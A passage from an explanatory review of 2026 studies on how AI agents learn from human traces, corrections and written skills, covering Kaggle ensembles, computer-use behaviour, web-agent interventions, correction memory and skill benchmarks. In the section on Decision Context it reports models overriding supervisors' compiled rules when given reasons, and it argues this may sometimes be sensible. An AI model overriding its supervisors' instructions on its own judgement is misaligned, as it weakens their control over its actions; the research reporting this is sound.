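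The agents' figures are less reliable than the human ones. Codex's come from ten runs of very different lengths. In the six longest, fewer than 5% of edits changed direction, while in two runs with fewer than ten edits, about 60% did. MLEvolve's zero results partly from how the researchers read its tree. They treated each path from the root to a final program as a separate trace, so when MLEvolve went back to an old program and started a new branch, the old program appeared as the previous step.

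The agents also had less time than people, twelve hours rather than weeks. They could grade their submissions as often as they liked, whereas Kaggle limits how often people can submit. Unlimited grading makes small adjustments more attractive, which may explain some of Codex's behaviour.

### Would working like people help?

Even a real difference doesn't show that an agent would do better by copying people. Competitors who changed ensemble weights more often tended to finish higher. Yet within a competitor's own history, an edit that only changed the weights made the next version 5.8 percentage points less likely to improve, while adding or changing a member made it 6.4 points more likely. Both can be true if strong competitors are more likely to have an ensemble to adjust. A developer who looked only at final rankings would tell agents to change weights more, even though Codex already did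 this too much.

Yan and colleagues tested this by giving Codex about a thousand tokens of advice based on their comparison at the start, with a reminder every 30 minutes. They advised it to begin with a small working program, build an ensemble early, validate by holding out each part of the training data in turn, and avoid making the same kind of change repeatedly. The next table gives the best score in each run, with two numbers where there were two runs. Lower is better for reading difficulty and brain activity, and higher is better for the others.

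| Competition | No advice | Advice and reminders | Reminders without the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | 0.510 | 0.505 / 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Transplant survival | 0.675 | 0.670 / 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Question quality | 0.371 | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Essay scoring | 0.771 | 0.817 / 0.808 | 0.796 |
| Brain activity | 1.050 | 0.718 | 1.377 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.545 | 0.877 | 0.583 |
| Credit default | 0.023 | 0.781 | 0.022 |

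Scores improved in five competitions and stayed about the same in two, which is encouraging. But the two largest gains came where Codex without advice did little better than guessing (a score of 0.5 on the X-rays is chance). Codex made only five edits in its credit-default run without advice. The advice may have helped more by fixing failed runs than by improving competent ones.

The results could also vary a lot by chance. Yan and colleagues estimate the noise at about 0.01, based on repeated runs in the two competitions where scores didn't improve. But in the brain-activity competition, reminders without the advice made the score worse by 0.33, as much as the full advice improved it. Yan and colleagues write that these reminders left scores at or below the baseline in every competition, but their figures show clear gains in three. In essay scoring, the reminders alone produced more than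 half as much improvement as the full advice.

It is also unclear how much the human records contributed, because much of the advice appears in ordinary machine-learning textbooks. A fairer test would compare it with equally long advice from someone who had never seen the traces. The gains also did not come from alternating between kinds of work as people do. People switched their main kind of work on about 14% of steps, the earlier Codex runs did so on 7%, and Codex with the advice did so on only 2%.

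### Steps that agents leave out

Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, looked at ordinary computer tasks, such as changing the theme of a presentation. They analysed 30 tasks done by eight sighted people, eight blind people who used a screen reader, and an agent working with and without one. They coded every trace at four levels:

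1. The input, such as a click or a key press.
2. What the input did and what changed as a result, such as selecting a button that closed a dialog box.
3. The method, chosen from a fixed list that includes searching and editing.
4. The goal, described in free wording.

Fixed rules assigned the first level of labels and part of the second, and Claude Sonnet 5 assigned the rest. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 77 to 87% of actions, depending on the type of label.

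The agent without a screen reader resembled sighted people far more in its methods than in its inputs. On a scale from 0 to 100, its inputs scored 42.8 for similarity to theirs, while sighted people's inputs scored 86.2 for similarity to each other. For methods, the scores were 73.5 and 76.8. In almost 97% of its runs, the agent finished with the goal that was most common among people.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues report that the agents left out many of the things people did along the way, such as looking for help, closing extra windows, and correcting mistakes or recovering from them. But the agent without a screen reader checked its work more often than sighted people did, so it wasn't careless in general.

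Some of these omissions may be harmless. Blind participants often sought help during a task, sometimes from their screen reader's assistant, and an agent that doesn't face the same obstacle has no reason to ask. Closing a spare window usually doesn't affect whether a file has been saved. A missing recovery step matters only if something went wrong for the agent, and the comparison doesn't connect the missing steps to failed tasks.

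Some people also used slower methods than others, as in the recordings that train computer-use agents. Three screen-reader users converted a spreadsheet file in 42, 70 and 100 actions. The fastest opened the "Save As" window with one key, while the slowest went through the menu item by item.

### When people step in

A correction is easier to interpret than a difference between two traces, because the person is responding to something the agent did. It also comes from a situation the agent reached by itself, as expert labels do in DAgger. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CowCorpus, a dataset for which 20 people each did 20 web tasks with an agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, and each person chose the other ten. Participants could pause the agent at any time, take over and hand control back.

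People did an average of 1.6 steps per standard task and 0.9 per task of their own, while the agent did 7.1 and 6.1. (These averages imply about 500 human steps in total, although the paper also gives a total of 1,476.) They stepped in for three main reasons:

- The agent had made a mistake or was repeating itself.
- It was heading for a result they didn't want, often because their instructions had been incomplete. Some people thought of naming a brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one.
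- The page was too difficult for it, for instance because of a captcha or an awkward menu.

So a correction doesn't always mean the agent made an error. The toothpaste buyer's correction adds a preference that nobody had told the agent about and that the next buyer may not share.

The researchers sorted the participants into four groups: those who rarely stepped in, those who stepped in late and finished the task themselves, those who took frequent turns with the agent, and those who made brief corrections early and gave control back. The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, and 20 people are too few to show that these are the natural types. But the differences matter for anyone who trains on corrections. When a person leaves an action alone, that is some evidence that the action was acceptable if the person often steps in, but very little if they never do.

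Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict when a person would step in, leaving out the group that never did. The best trained model, based on Gemma 27B, was right on 85.3% of steps. People stepped in so rarely that a program that always predicts "no intervention" is right equally often. The abstract reports an improvement in accuracy of 61.4 to 63.4%, measured against the same models before training, which did very badly.

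F1 for interventions is a better guide. The trained Gemma scored 0.302, compared with 0.286 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.257 for a program that always predicts an intervention. Only about 37 of the 251 test steps were interventions, so the ranking could easily change with more data. The timing of corrections therefore seems hard to predict, at least for the 2024 and 2025 models tested.

The team used such predictions to decide when a web agent should ask for input, and users rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than the earlier one. Only four of the 16 raters had used both versions, and people weren't randomly assigned to versions. The study measured satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether the agent completed more tasks.

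### From a correction to a rule

A correction given to an agent is usually lost when the session ends. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that keeps corrections and applies them later. Suppose a customer-support agent searches the help pages before looking up a customer's order, and its supervisor writes, "No, check the order first." The system handles this correction in four steps.

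1. **Capture.** A program looks for words such as "wrong" or "instead" in the supervisor's message, and asks a language model about unclear cases. It marks the message as a correction, an acceptance or a new request. Claude Sonnet 4 also searches the agent's tool calls for failures that a later attempt fixed.
2. **Compile.** The system groups a person's successive corrections until they accept the result. Claude Sonnet 4 turns the group into a command, for example "Look up the order before searching the help pages." A newer rule from the same person replaces an older one.
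3. **Attach a trigger.** The model finds the point in the recorded session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. Here that point is the customer's request, before the agent's first search.
4. **Deliver.** Rules about format, and others that fit the request, reach the agent before it starts. The rest arrive between tool calls, when the agent's situation resembles the trigger.

If two people have given conflicting rules, the system follows the rule of whichever person is using the agent. If neither person is using it, the system follows the rule supported by more corrections, or neither rule if they are tied.

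The benchmark has 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. In each, the agent receives a correction while working on one case and then must apply it to another. The tools return prepared results, so every system works with the same information. GPT-4 grades compliance, meaning how fully the agent did what the correction required, and a program checks details such as which tools the agent called. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 10% without memory.

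The second column of the table leaves out ten scenarios in which the lesson comes from the agent's own tool calls and no person gives a correction.

| What the system provides | All 71 scenarios | 61 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from raw logs | 55% | 62% |
| Passages with notes on what happened | 63% | 70% |
| Corrections stored in a graph that links people, subjects and actions | 70% | 81% |
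| The graph and rules from failed tool calls | 82% | 83% |
| Compiled rules with triggers | 95% | 96% |

The rules from failed tool calls account for nearly all of the rise from 70% to 82%, and they barely affected the scenarios that involve human corrections. In those scenarios, compliance rose when the system organized the corrections in a graph and rose again when it turned them into rules.

The last step simultaneously added compiled commands, triggers, a method for settling conflicts and a new way of delivering rules, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The final system also used only about 159 tokens per request, compared with 1,705 for the raw logs. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the timing, one could test the agent with the compiled rules given all at once, and with the original corrections given at the trigger points.

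Turning a record into a procedure doesn't guarantee an improvement. Vahdat and Vaezipoor also adapted two earlier systems, Agent Workflow Memory and Memp, which derive general procedures from traces. These scored 34% and 49%, both below the score for raw logs. Vahdat and Vaezipoor built their own system, the benchmark and the adapted versions of the competing systems, and they wrote the corrections, so someone else's benchmark might favour a different design. Their final system scored between 93% and 97% with six models, including GPT-5.5, so the result at least doesn't depend on one model.

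Compliance also doesn't guarantee success, because an agent that faithfully applies a supervisor's mistaken correction still gets the full compliance score.

### Rules in the wrong place

A stored rule can make an agent worse by changing something it already did correctly. The benchmark tests for this with some scenarios where a rule from one job, customer or user shouldn't affect another, and others where the person meant an instruction to apply only once.

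In one scenario on negative transfer, the agent scored 100% without any memory. Its score fell to 40% with raw logs and to zero with each of the next three systems, then returned to 100% with the final system, which used compiled rules and triggers. The final system passed all seven scenarios that the agent had passed without memory, while every earlier version failed at least one. Seven is a small sample, and the final system scored only 65% in another scenario, on keeping rules separate. But an average compliance score would hide cases where memory makes the agent fail something it could already do, so tests of any memory system should check for them.

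Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each rule. Compliance stayed the same or fell slightly with every model they tested. They suggest that a model given a reason judges the rule and sometimes overrides it. This is evidence against adding reasons when the aim is obedience, but weaker evidence about whether reasons improve judgement. If the supervisor's rule is to look up the order because most complaints concern late orders, an agent that knows the reason might sensibly skip the lookup for a customer who hasn't bought anything yet, and a compliance test might count that as a failure. The reasons tested were also justifications attached to compiled rules, so reasons in the supervisors' own words might work differently.

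### Procedures written for a whole class of tasks

A trace records one attempt, including accidents, detours and details that matter only in that case. The reader has to work out which steps were necessary and what to do if something goes differently. Someone writing a procedure selects the important steps and can state when to use them, what to check and how to handle cases that never came up in a particular session. A procedure also loses information, since its writer may leave out a step that seemed obvious or describe what people should do instead of what they did. In a prompt, a procedure also gives the model fewer specific answers to copy. Copying such answers is a problem in the 11–20 game.

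*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such procedures in the form of "skills", which are folders of instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material. Under the benchmark's rules, a skill may not contain the answer to a test task or the exact commands that solve it. In the first version, from February 2026, skills that people had selected and reviewed raised the average pass rate on 84 tasks from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. In a later version, with 87 tasks and newer models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gain was nearly the same, from 33.9% to 50.5%.

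These are large improvements, but the team chose tasks that were much easier with a skill and rejected those that needed no guidance, so the gain on an ordinary mixture of work would probably be smaller. The study also had no control with irrelevant text of the same length. And it isn't a direct test of human traces, because the skills didn't have to come from recorded work. Contributors had to write the task instructions themselves, but the skills only had to be correct and useful for similar tasks, so a model may have written parts of some skills.

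Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some prescribed a needlessly heavy method, some replaced a better approach that the agent would otherwise have used, and some led it to software it couldn't debug. The largest drop was 7.4 points, compared with 39.3 in the first version. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, attributes the 39.3-point drop to conflicting guidance on tasks that the model already did well. Both this damage and the negative transfer in Decision Context come from instructions that don't make clear when they apply.

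Shorter skills seemed to work better. Tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained about 20 points, while those with the most comprehensive documentation gained only 0.7. But the tasks were different, and those with long documentation may have been harder to help with. Running the same task with the full and shortened versions of one skill would be a better test.

When models wrote their own skills before attempting a task, pass rates in the first version were 1.3 points lower than with no skill. In the later version they were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower. Li and colleagues note that part of this deficit may come from the setup, in which one session writes the skill and another has to find and use it. Even so, the skills that models wrote from what they already knew were clearly no substitute for a good procedure.

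The result is different when the model can test what it writes. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had an agent write a skill, study its scored attempts with that skill, and revise it. The table gives pass rates on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model.

| Skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the model before trying the task | 42.9% |
| Selected and reviewed by people | 56.4% |
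| Revised by an agent after scored attempts | 60.7% |

An agent can benefit from collecting its own successful examples but not from writing itself a procedure in advance, because the examples, like the revised skills, contain information about what worked that the model didn't have before it tried.

The comparison with people's skills isn't entirely fair, because the agent tailored each skill to one task, while people's had to suit a whole class of tasks. The method also needs a program to score the attempts, and revising one skill used about 8.7 million input tokens. The averages also don't show how much the results varied by field. The agent's skills did far better in mathematics (92% against 40%), but people's did better in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). Tao and colleagues don't explain this pattern. People's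 skills in those three fields may contain conventions and facts that an agent is unlikely to discover in a few attempts. If so, asking an experienced person would still be the easier way to get them.
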